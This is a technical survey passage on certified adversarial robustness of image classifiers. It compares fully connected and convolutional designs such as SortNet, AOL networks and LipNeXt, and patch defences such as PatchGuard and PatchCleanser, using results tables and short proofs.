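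Each of the two class scores therefore has a total of at most 1, so the lead of one over the other has a total of at most 2, and at least one of the white pixels changes the lead by at most $2/d$. The lead must change sign between the black image and the image with that white pixel, so one of the two images has a margin of at most $1/d$ and a certified radius of at most $1/(2d)$. With 784 pixels, that radius is at most about 0.0006.

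Taking the maximum pixel value avoids the problem. The maximum goes from 0 to 1 whichever pixel turns white, so its total is $d$. A distance unit with $w$ and $b$ set to zero computes this maximum for pixel values between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that two layers of distance units can represent any Boolean function.

The theorem applies to both fully connected and convolutional networks, so it gives fully connected networks no advantage. A convolution is also a weighted sum, and sharing the weights doesn't change the argument. The theorem doesn't cover max pooling, which isn't a weighted sum. In the OR example, a convolutional network that ended with global max pooling could reach the full radius of $\tfrac12$.

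The limit also doesn't apply to the convolutional networks trained with IBP. Their weights don't have to keep each layer 1-Lipschitz, and the verifier calculates bounds separately for each image.

### From sorting pairs to sorting everything

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proposed GroupSort, an earlier design that also used more than weighted sums. It sorts the values in small groups of units and passes them on in order. Their experiments used fully connected networks, though they say the same principles hold for convolutional ones. The practical version, MaxMin, sorts only pairs to save computation.

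MaxMin sorts values only in pairs, so a shallow MaxMin network cannot accurately compute the maximum of many inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, a MaxMin network with $M$ layers has a worst-case error of at least $\tfrac12 - 2^{M-2}/d$. For four layers and 784 inputs this bound is 0.495, barely below the worst-case error of 0.5 from always outputting one half.

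SortNet, the design that Zhang and colleagues propose, sorts all of a unit's inputs:

$$y = \sum_i w_i\, s_i, \qquad s = \mathrm{sort}\big(\sigma(x + b)\big), \qquad \sum_i |w_i| \le 1$$

The unit adds a constant $b_i$ to each input, applies a 1-Lipschitz function $\sigma$, sorts the results in descending order, and takes a weighted sum. Adding constants doesn't affect how far the values move, and sorting can't enlarge the biggest change. If no value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, then the largest value, the second largest, and so on also change by at most $\varepsilon$. The limit on the weights then keeps the sum's change within $\varepsilon$.

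If the first weight is 1, the others are 0 and $\sigma$ is the absolute value, the unit is a distance unit. In practice, the weights follow a geometric series, $w_i = (1-\rho)\rho^{i-1}$, so training can replace the sort with the maximum of a random subset of the values. For example, if $\rho$ is one half and the values are 5, 3 and 1, the weighted sum is 2.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 = 3.375. If we instead keep each value with probability one half and take the largest one kept (or 0 if none is kept), the average result is also 3.375.

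The basic SortNet has five layers for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10, with 5,120 units in each hidden layer. Connecting two hidden layers takes about 26 million constants. In 2022, SortNet certified 93.4% of MNIST at 0.3 (clean accuracy 98.5%) and 40.4% of CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (clean accuracy 54.8%). On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it certified 56.7% on its own and 56.9% with a small ordinary ReLU network on top (clean accuracy 67.7% with the added network).

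Not all of these results were records, since a ReLU network trained with COLT, an earlier method that also combines attacks with bounds, had already reached 60.5% at 2/255. Certifying that network took on the order of 100,000 seconds, more than a day, while SortNet certified the CIFAR-10 test set in 8 seconds.

### Results in 2026

The next table compares SortNet with AD-CERT. In every row, AD-CERT had the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in the June 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues. The attack was AutoAttack for the convolutional networks and 100-step PGD for SortNet. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

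| Dataset and radius | AD-CERT (convolutional): clean | Certified | Under attack | SortNet (fully connected): clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | 98.55% | 99.01% | 98.14% | 98.21% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | 94.64% | 98.46% | 93.40% | 94.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% | 67.72% | 56.94% | 57.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% | 54.84% | 40.39% | 41.50% |
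| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | 31.14% | 25.69% | 18.18% | 21.57% |

The lower and upper bounds on true robust accuracy are close enough here to show which network is more robust in every setting except MNIST at 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the convolutional network is more robust on these test images, because its certified accuracy is higher than SortNet's accuracy under attack. At 8/255, SortNet is more robust, because its certified accuracy is higher than the convolutional network's accuracy under attack. A stronger attack or verifier would not change either result.

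The result at 8/255 has stood for several years. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that specialised designs such as SortNet did better there, although their own losses gave the best results elsewhere. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, then raised SortNet's certified accuracy to 41.78%, with a clean accuracy of 54.75%. They trained it on 30% real images and 70% images from a generative model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. No result in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is higher at this radius. The convolutional networks in that comparison didn't use generated images, so SortNet's earlier 40.39% is the fairer comparison.

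De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this radius, at least when they have to be trained to be provable. They still seem able to be robust. The adversarially trained teacher for AD-CERT at 8/255 had an accuracy of 73.6% on clean images and 42.0% under AutoAttack, slightly higher than SortNet's accuracy under PGD. But when Melis and colleagues ran the verifier on the teacher for ten images, allowing 1,000 seconds for each, it couldn't certify any of them. Making the network provable reduced its accuracy by almost 20 percentage points on clean images and by about 5 under attack.

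### Connections or units

The training loss also had a large effect at 2/255, so the convolutional networks' lead there may not be due to convolution alone. In the same comparison, a convolutional network trained on interval bounds alone reached 55.99% certified accuracy and 67.49% clean accuracy, close to SortNet's 56.94% and 67.72%. The convolutional design moved ahead when researchers combined the bounds with attacks, which raised both accuracies by about ten points. The three papers on these new losses don't show whether a fully connected ReLU network would gain as much, because their main experiments all use a seven-layer convolutional design.

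Much of the lead at 2/255 also comes from classifying more clean images correctly. AD-CERT certified 82% of the images it classified correctly, and SortNet certified 84%. On TinyImageNet, the shares were 70% and 71%. This fits the theory that convolution helps a network learn image tasks from limited data. However, a network can also raise its certified share by misclassifying the images that are hardest to certify.

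SortNet's lead at 8/255 is more likely due to its unit than to its full connections. MaxMin networks are also fully connected and 1-Lipschitz in $\ell_\infty$, but on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 they certified only 2% of the images, with a clean accuracy of 97%. Distance networks certified 93.2% and SortNet 93.4%, so full connection clearly isn't enough. The networks were also trained differently, but one would expect such a large gap from the theorem about sorting pairs.

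Training matters for distance networks too. In 2022, a new training method raised a plain distance network's certified accuracy at 8/255 from 33.3% to 40.1%, 0.3 percentage points below SortNet. Altstidl and colleagues got only 34.3% when they retrained a distance network without generated images. The gap of almost six points between these two versions of the same design is larger than SortNet's lead over the best convolutional network. SortNet was easier to reproduce, reaching 39.7%.

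Training a fully connected ReLU network with the same losses, data and verifier as the convolutional ones would help separate the effect of how units are connected from the effect of the type of unit. For random weights, the estimates in the previous section give wider intervals for a fully connected layer with thousands of inputs than for a convolution with 64 filters. This would put the fully connected network at a disadvantage early in training, but starting weights chosen to control the growth of the intervals could remove much of that disadvantage.

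The other is to build a convolutional distance network, which Zhang and colleagues left to future work. The certificate would be just as simple, because a distance unit remains 1-Lipschitz if it reads only a small window and shares its stored pattern with other positions. A fully connected distance network may also be harder to train to use only local connections than an ordinary one. Setting a weight to zero disconnects an input from an ordinary unit, but an input to a distance unit can still produce the largest difference when its stored value is zero. To ignore that input, the unit has to shift the stored values for all the inputs it uses so that their differences are always larger.

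Small windows would also save computation. Doubling the width of a fully connected layer and the layer before it quadruples the work. Altstidl and colleagues enlarged their $\ell_2$ networks but found that the same experiment required too much computation for SortNet and distance networks, so they didn't test whether larger ones would do better at 8/255.

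## Networks built to be certifiable in l2

In $\ell_2$, fully connected and convolutional networks can use the same units and the same certificate, so they are easier to compare than the two $\ell_\infty$ designs of the previous section. In the closest comparison, from 2022, a fully connected network came second among four designs. The networks with the highest certified accuracy since then all share weights across positions and combine neighbouring positions. But their lead also depends on their size and on generated training images, and one of the larger improvements came from adding fully connected layers.

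### The certificate

By the formula in the first section, an answer that a 1-Lipschitz network gives with margin $m$ is safe within the $\ell_2$ radius

$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Most papers report certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, which requires a margin of 0.2. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 0.65/255, less than one brightness level.

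The certificate is useless for an ordinary network because the known bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is far too large. In *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, Prach and Lampert (2022) trained a standard convolutional network that classified 83.4% of CIFAR-10 correctly, but its certified accuracy was 0% even at a radius of 36/255.

Dividing each layer's weights by the layer's spectral norm makes every layer 1-Lipschitz. This gives valid certificates, but the certified radii are usually small. Suppose a layer preserves lengths in one direction and halves them in another. After ten such layers with the same directions, a difference between two images along the second direction has shrunk by a factor of 1,024. If that difference separates two classes, the margin and the certified radius shrink with it.

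Designers therefore prefer layers that preserve lengths in every direction. A square matrix does this if it is orthogonal, which means its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Most of these networks also replace the ReLU with MaxMin, which preserves length because it only reorders values.

### Why an orthogonal convolution is hard to build

Several standard methods turn an arbitrary matrix into an orthogonal one. A convolution is harder to make orthogonal because the large matrix that represents it must also keep its zeros and repeated entries.

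A convolutional layer can increase the l2 length of its input even when each filter has length 1. On the ring of five inputs from the first section, a filter with three weights of $1/\sqrt{3}$ has length 1, but each input appears in three windows, and the layer multiplies a constant pattern by $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73.

For a general filter with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ on this ring, the rows of the matrix must have length 1 and be at right angles. Multiplying each row by itself, by its neighbour and by the row two places away gives three conditions:

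$$a^2 + b^2 + c^2 = 1, \qquad b\,(a + c) = 0, \qquad ac = 0$$

The last condition makes $a$ or $c$ zero, and the middle one then leaves only one nonzero weight. That weight is 1 or −1, so the layer can only shift its input around the ring and possibly reverse its sign.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, state this as a theorem for images: a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves all lengths only if it is a shift, up to sign. As on the ring, the reason is that when a filter slides along a copy of itself until only the two ends overlap, the product of the end weights has to be zero. This argument needs a filter no wider than about half the image. The theorem as stated omits this condition, but wider filters can break the rule, as an example below shows.

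Convolutions with several channels have more freedom because they can also mix the channels at each position. It is hard to find a method that lets training search through the orthogonal ones.

### Two constructions

The Cayley transform starts from a matrix $A$ that changes sign when transposed, which one can get from any square matrix $V$ as $V - V^\top$. It returns the orthogonal matrix

$$W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}$$

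For example,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{gives}\quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Training adjusts $V$ freely, and $W$ is orthogonal whatever $V$ is.

For a convolution with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 image, $A$ would have 65,536 rows, and inverting a matrix that size at every training step would take far too much computation. Trockman and Kolter avoided this in 2021 by using convolutions that wrap around at the image edges, which the Fourier transform splits into one small matrix per frequency. The transform preserves lengths, so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when each small matrix preserves lengths. The method inverts 1,024 matrices with 64 rows each, which takes about a million times less computation.

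The price is locality. On the ring of five, a filter with weights $-\tfrac12$, 0 and $\tfrac12$ reads only two neighbours. The Cayley transform turns it into a filter that reads all five positions, with weights

$$\tfrac{17}{41}, \quad \tfrac{26}{41}, \quad \tfrac{6}{41}, \quad \tfrac{14}{41}, \quad -\tfrac{22}{41}$$

This filter preserves all lengths and isn't a shift, so it is also the exception to the theorem. Brau and colleagues point out that methods of this type generally produce filters as large as the image, so networks apply them in the frequency domain instead of converting them back to the spatial domain. Such a layer shares weights across positions but is no longer strictly local.

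Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, also work with frequencies. Their network, BRONet, uses reflections instead of the Cayley transform. A reflection preserves lengths because it reverses some directions and leaves the others unchanged. Reversing only a few directions requires inverting a smaller matrix.

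Prach and Lampert's method, AOL, keeps the small window but gives up exact orthogonality. It divides each column $p_i$ of a weight matrix by

$$\sqrt{\sum_j |p_i \cdot p_j|}$$

and they prove that the resulting matrix never increases a length. Take the columns $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The dot products of the first column with both columns add up to 2, and those of the second add up to 3, so AOL divides the columns by $\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{3}$. The new matrix preserves lengths in one direction and shrinks them to 41% in another. If the columns had been at right angles, AOL would only have scaled each to length 1, and nothing would have shrunk. Training therefore tends to find nearly orthogonal columns, because they allow larger margins.

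For a convolution, AOL uses the dot products of the filter with shifted copies of itself, and their number depends on the size of the filter, not the image. The dot products of the filter with three weights of $1/\sqrt{3}$ add up to 3, so AOL divides the filter by $\sqrt{3}$. This gives the averaging filter from the section on untrained networks, which preserves only the constant pattern among the wave patterns on the ring.

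### A nearly matched comparison

AOL works for both kinds of layer, so Prach and Lampert could train a fully connected network and several convolutional ones with the same method. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for four designs.

| Design | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 67.9% | 59.1% | 43.1% | 17.6% |
| Convolutional, channels double as the image shrinks | 65.0% | 56.4% | 39.9% | 15.8% |
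| Convolutional, channels quadruple as the image shrinks | 68.4% | 60.3% | 44.8% | 19.9% |
| Convolutional, widely spaced filter weights | 62.7% | 54.2% | 38.3% | 14.9% |

The best and worst convolutional designs differ by about six points at 36/255, and the fully connected network falls between them. This suggests that the choice of convolutional design matters more than whether the network is convolutional.

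The fully connected network and the best convolutional one are the most closely matched pair, since most layers of both have 4,096 units. According to the published layer sizes, the fully connected network has nine layers and about 147 million weights, while the convolutional one has 27 layers and about 15 million. The convolutional network does 1.2 points better with about a tenth of the weights, but its greater depth could account for the difference.

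The last six layers of the best convolutional network are fully connected, because its feature maps shrink to a single position and a convolution on a single position is an ordinary fully connected layer. The paper's main design has 14 convolutional layers followed by 14 fully connected ones. Its smallest version has about 19 million weights and 62.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, higher than any of the four designs in the table.

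The network in the last row of the table has non-local filters. It follows the plan of the second row but spreads the filter weights far apart, so that each unit reads distant pixels instead of neighbours. It also wraps around at the edges. Its certified accuracy at 36/255 was 2.2 points lower than the second row's, and its clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower. For all four networks, between 86% and 88% of the correctly classified images were certified, so the differences in certified accuracy come mostly from differences in clean accuracy.

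Training settings had a larger effect than any of these designs. The loss that Prach and Lampert use subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score, which pushes training towards a wider margin between that score and the others. As this amount varied, the certified accuracy of their smallest main network ranged from 45% to 63% at a radius of 36/255 and from 0% to 31% at a radius of 1. A fair comparison of architectures would have to tune this amount separately for each one.

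### A certifier with a proof of its own

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote a certifier for fully connected ReLU networks in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour. They wrote it in response to errors they had found in earlier code, one of which the first section describes.

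The earlier method can certify too large a radius because it estimates each layer's spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random starting vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so if the program stops too soon, it underestimates the Lipschitz constant.

The new certifier computes an upper bound on a matrix's spectral norm. It starts with the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is always at least as large as the spectral norm. To tighten this bound, it repeatedly replaces the matrix $M$ with $M^\top M$, which squares the factors by which it stretches each direction, so the largest soon outweighs the rest. It then computes the same bound for the new matrix and takes the corresponding root, which is a square root after one step and a fourth root after two. For a matrix that preserves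 one direction and halves another, the spectral norm is 1, and the bound is 1.118 at the start, 1.015 after one step and 1.0005 after two.

Tobler and colleagues applied the certifier to three networks they had trained for robustness. On MNIST, a network with eight hidden layers of 128 units had a certified accuracy of 95.40% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.3. The best convolutional result they cite, from 2021, is 95.7%.

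A difference of 0.3 points between two lower bounds can't show which network is more robust. Attacks changed the fully connected network's answer on about 2.5% of the test images, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 97.5%. The result does show that a small fully connected network, with about 216,000 weights, can be provably robust on an easy task.

On CIFAR-10, the gap is much larger. The fully connected network had a certified accuracy of 35.95% at 36/255 and a clean accuracy of 57.7%. For comparison, Tobler and colleagues cite the 78.1% reported in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023). Tobler and colleagues suggest that fully connected ReLU networks may not have the capacity to be both accurate and robust on this dataset.

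Prach and Lampert's fully connected network certified 59.1% at the same radius. This closes 23 of the 42 points without any convolution, which suggests that much of the gap has causes other than the lack of convolution. The network had MaxMin units instead of ReLUs and about 80 times as many weights as the verified network, which also lacked bias terms. Generated training images explain part of the remaining 19 points. When Hu, Leino and colleagues trained their network on real images only, it certified 69.2%, ten points more than the fully connected one.

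### Fully connected layers after a convolutional network

The network that reached 78.1% is a mixture that Hu, Leino and colleagues built by adding components one at a time to LiResNet, a convolutional design with 12 residual blocks of 512 channels. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255. The variants marked "not kept" were side experiments.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 70.0% | 41.5% |
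| 8 layers that mix all positions, after the convolutions (not kept) | 70.2% | 41.2% |
| One such layer after every convolution (not kept) | 70.3% | 41.7% |
| 8 fully connected layers before the output | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| 16 fully connected layers instead (not kept) | 73.7% | 44.0% |
| Orthogonal weights in the layers that flatten the feature maps | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| Orthogonal weights in the 8 added layers, with residual connections | 75.6% | 46.5% |
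| More and better generated images | 78.1% | 50.1% |

The fully connected layers and the changes to their weights raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.6 points. Layers that combine distant positions using the same weights for every channel made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from merely letting the convolutional part see the whole image.

Hu, Leino and colleagues attribute the gain to capacity, the ability to fit data. Ordinary networks have so much capacity that large fully connected layers tend to make them memorise the training images. A network with a small Lipschitz constant has too little. Adding blocks to LiResNet stopped helping much after about a dozen, when it still couldn't fit all the CIFAR-10 training images. Eight fully connected layers of 2,048 units add about 34 million weights but little computation, and the limit on the Lipschitz constant keeps them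 from overfitting much.

This explanation fits Bubeck and Sellke's law that a smooth fit needs many weights. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of full connection from the effect of more weights, because the table doesn't include a convolutional network with the same 34 million extra weights.

The method for making the added layers orthogonal also affected certified accuracy. With everything else equal, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.4% with AOL, 77.2% with the Cayley transform and 78.1% with the paper's own Cholesky-based method. Unconstrained layers, with a penalty on their spectral norms during training, reached 77.0%. The convolutional layers used the same kind of penalty throughout, because orthogonalising them would have required Fourier transforms.

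The training images had the largest effect. The final network was trained on three generated images for every real one. Without generated images it certified 69.2%, nearly nine points less, and without real ones 75.4%. Hu, Leino and colleagues think generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, so the network uses less of its limited capacity on unusual examples. Since the data alone can make this much difference, one can't compare architectures across papers without checking the training images each used.

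### LipNeXt and its rivals

LipNeXt is based on the theorem that a small orthogonal filter on one channel can only be a shift, so the network doesn't need to learn that filter. It can shift some of its channels by one position and learn only the matrices that mix the channels.

Each block first adds a learned number, called a positional embedding, to every position. It then multiplies the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix $R$, moves one sixteenth of the channels one step in each of the four directions, and multiplies by $R^\top$. Next, it applies another orthogonal matrix and a simple nonlinearity. Adding constants doesn't affect distances, and every other step preserves lengths.

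Training keeps the matrices orthogonal by multiplying them by rotations instead of adding a correction to the weights. The steps are small enough that a few matrix multiplications approximate each rotation well. The network needs no Fourier transforms or complex numbers, so Hu, Hu and Fredrikson could train it at low numerical precision and scale it up to two billion weights.

The table compares results on CIFAR-10. The first row shows the network of Hu, Leino and colleagues. Its results without generated images come from a later comparison.

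| Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with fully connected layers | 83 million | no | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| LiResNet with fully connected layers | 83 million | yes | 87.0% | 78.1% | 53.5% |
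| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

At similar size and without generated images, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher than BRONet's at 36/255 and 3.4 points higher at 108/255. The papers use different training losses, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference. The largest AOL network from 2022 has a higher certified accuracy at 108/255, 49.0%, but its clean accuracy is ten points lower. Enlarging LipNeXt without adding images raised its clean accuracy and lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute to overfitting.

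LipNeXt, with two billion weights, reached 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, the highest figure in the January 2026 comparison of networks with deterministic certificates. BRONet, with 86 million weights, reached 37.6% when trained without generated images and 40.7% when trained with them. The comparison excludes transformers because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

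### A convolution under another name

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson describe LipNeXt as free of convolutions, which might suggest that the leading design supports the case for fully connected networks. It doesn't, because the network still applies the same matrices at every position and combines only neighbouring positions in each block. Let $T_k$ be the operation that moves the whole image one step in direction $k$, or leaves it in place, and let $P_k$ keep only the channels that the block moves that way. The shifting step, including the multiplications by $R$ and $R^\top$, is then

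$$\sum_{k} \big(R^\top P_k R\big)\, T_k$$

This is a convolution with a plus-shaped window of five positions. Its filter weights are the entries of the five matrices $R^\top P_k R$. LipNeXt avoids the usual way of learning and computing a convolution, but it keeps weight sharing and locality. Brau and colleagues likewise describe it as emulating a convolution.

The shifts have no weights, so removing them changes a unit's receptive field but not the size of the network. The table gives results for this and other variations of the network with 256 million weights, on CIFAR-10 without generated images. The last column is certified accuracy at 36/255 divided by clean accuracy.

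| Variation | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 85.0% | 73.2% | 86.1% |
| No shifts | 62.2% | 53.6% | 86.2% |
| All channels shifted | 79.0% | 67.4% | 85.3% |
| No positional embedding | 84.3% | 72.1% | 85.5% |
| Zero padding, with positional embedding | 84.6% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| Zero padding, no positional embedding | 84.5% | 72.4% | 85.7% |

Without shifts, the blocks process each position separately, and certified accuracy drops by almost 20 points. The network still certifies the same share of the images it classifies correctly, so combining neighbouring positions raises certified accuracy by helping the network recognise more images. The experiment compares local connections with none, so it doesn't show whether connecting all positions would work better.

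Shifting every channel is also worse than shifting a quarter of them. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson suspect that when every channel is shifted, the network loses information about where each feature was.

The final pooling step takes the Euclidean length of each feature map, which doesn't depend on where the features are. With edges that wrap around and no positional embedding, the blocks and the pooling together are exactly shift invariant. Adding the embedding removes this invariance, and it raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and certified accuracy by 1.1. Zero padding also gives the network some information about position, because the edges look different from the middle, and without an embedding it did slightly better than wrapping around.

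The effect is in the same direction as in the padding experiment of Singla and colleagues, where the more shift-invariant networks were less robust. But it is far smaller, and better clean accuracy accounts for about half of it. The remaining half a point could easily be chance, since the table gives only one figure for each variation.

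## Certificates against patches and certificates from random noise

In the attacks so far, the attacker could change every pixel slightly. With an adversarial patch, such as a printed sticker on a traffic sign, the attacker can change pixels only inside one small square, but by any amount. The locality of convolutional layers gives a direct proof of robustness against patches, which fully connected layers can't provide. However, a later method that works with any classifier has much higher certified accuracy. Randomised smoothing, which certifies against $\ell_2$ perturbations, also works with any classifier, so the architecture affects the certificate only through the classifier's accuracy on noisy images.

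### Counting the windows a patch can touch

Suppose each unit in the last convolutional layer sees a window of the image $r$ pixels wide, and neighbouring windows start $s$ pixels apart. Along one axis, a window overlaps a patch of width $p$ if it starts at one of the patch's $p$ pixels or at one of the $r-1$ pixels before it. Only one starting point in every $s$ has a window, so the patch touches at most

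$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

windows along each axis.

For example, a patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of a 224-pixel image. If the windows are 17 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart, the formula gives 48/8 = 6, so the patch touches at most 36 of the 26 × 26 = 676 windows, or about 5%. The other 640 units give the same output whatever the patch contains. In a fully connected layer, every unit reads every pixel, so the patch can change all of them. This argument doesn't depend on weight sharing, so a locally connected layer would give the same count.

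Most convolutional networks get no benefit from the count because their windows grow with depth. In ResNet-50, the final units have windows 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked this network with patches covering 3% of the image, and it misclassified 99.9% of the ImageNet images they tested. They based their defence on BagNet-17, a variant of ResNet-50 that replaces many 3 by 3 filters with single-pixel ones to keep the windows 17 pixels wide.

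### From the count to a certificate

Even with small windows, a patch can change the answer of a network that averages its local outputs, because it can make the values in 36 windows large enough to outweigh the other 640. An earlier defence, Clipped BagNet, prevents this by passing each local class score $u$ through $\tanh(0.05u - 1)$, which always lies between −1 and 1. The 36 windows can then favour a wrong class over the correct one by at most 72 in total. If the remaining windows favour the correct class by more than 72 wherever the patch is, the answer can't change. With a fully connected layer, the patch would affect every output, so this condition could never hold.

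PatchGuard removes suspicious evidence instead of only limiting it. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero, finds the 6 by 6 block of windows with the most evidence for that class, and leaves this block out of the total. Let $t$ be the evidence for a wrong class outside the attacked block, $e$ the evidence inside it, and $e'$ the evidence in the block that PatchGuard removes. The class keeps

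$$t + e - e' \le t$$

because the removed block has at least as much evidence as the attacked one. However large the attacker makes $e$, the wrong class can't end up with more than $t$. The worst the attacker can do to the correct class is to erase its evidence in the attacked block, after which PatchGuard removes another block. If the correct class still leads for every possible patch position, the image is provably safe.

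PatchGuard also uses the fact that the corrupted windows are next to each other. Suppose 11 consecutive windows each vote for a class, in the repeating pattern right, right, wrong, and a patch can change any three neighbours. The right class leads by five votes, eight to three. A certificate that only counts votes needs a lead of more than six, since each changed vote can reduce the lead by two. But any three neighbours include only two right votes, so the attacker can at most narrow the vote to six to five. PatchGuard can certify this case because its rule leaves at least four right votes against at most two wrong ones.

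The certified accuracies on ImageNet were:

| Defence | Clean | Patch of 1% | Patch of 2% | Patch of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | 54–55% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |

Much of PatchGuard's lead comes from training. With ordinary training, PatchGuard certified 13.3% against the 2% patch. The rest of the gain came from masking out the strongest block of evidence for the correct class while training BagNet.

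*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) certifies against patches without relying on small windows. It uses interval bounds, which also work for fully connected networks. On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, it certified 30.8% of images, compared with 47.3% for PatchGuard with BagNet-17. Its training took too much computation for large networks or high-resolution images.

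### The best window size

With smaller windows, a patch corrupts fewer units, but each unit has less of the image to recognise. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues compared three versions of BagNet on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 192 pixels. The clean accuracies are for PatchGuard set up against the smallest patch.

| Window width | Clean | Patch of 0.4% | Patch of 2.4% | Patch of 6.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
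| 33 pixels | 89.8% | 61.0% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| 17 pixels | 84.5% | 63.8% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| 9 pixels | 75.7% | 62.4% | 51.7% | 37.5% |

The network with the smallest windows has the lowest clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy against the largest patch is nearly twice that of the network with the largest windows. This is good evidence that locality itself helps with this kind of certificate, although networks with smaller filters also have fewer weights. On ImageNette, an easier set of ten ImageNet classes, the differences are smaller, and the 17-pixel windows do best against a 3% patch, at 83.0%.

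### Masking the image

Certified accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, so small windows also limit the accuracy a defence can certify. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids this limit by covering parts of the image instead of restricting the network. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, it uses 36 square masks, each 64 pixels wide, placed so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is.

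PatchCleanser first classifies the image under each mask separately. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer. If they don't, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds each possible second mask in turn. It accepts the minority answer if all the new answers agree with it. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

The certificate requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The final answer is then correct for any patch, for three reasons:

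- The mask that covers the patch gives the correct answer, so the 36 answers can't all agree on a wrong one.
- A wrong minority answer fails the test, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the correct answer.
- If the majority is wrong, the mask that covers the patch gives a correct minority answer. This answer passes the test, because no second mask can bring the patch back.

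This proof makes no assumptions about the network, so the same certificate can be used to compare architectures. Like the MLP-Mixer in the attack studies, ResMLP has no local filters but shares weights across positions, so it isn't a plain fully connected network.

| Network | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: certified, 2% patch | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: certified, 2.4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
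| ResNet (convolutional) | 81.6% | 53.0% | 97.8% | 78.8% |
| ResMLP | 79.4% | 53.8% | 97.0% | 78.0% |
| Vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% | 98.7% | 89.1% |

The convolutional network and ResMLP are within a point of each other on both datasets, so local filters give no clear advantage here. All three networks started from published weights, so differences in training could hide a small effect. Even the lowest ImageNet figure is twice PatchGuard's 26.0%. But PatchCleanser needs more computation, taking 672 milliseconds per image with a vision transformer, compared with 44 for PatchGuard with BagNet.

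### Votes from narrow columns

Derandomised smoothing, another patch defence, gets its locality from the image instead of the network. It hides everything except one narrow column, has the network classify what remains, and repeats this for every column position. Each result counts as a vote, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. With 19-pixel columns on a 224-pixel image, the window formula with $s = 1$ gives at most 50 of the 224 columns that a 32-pixel patch can touch. The patch therefore cannot overturn a lead of more than 100 votes. Any network can be used, including a fully connected one, but it must be able to recognise an image from a narrow strip.

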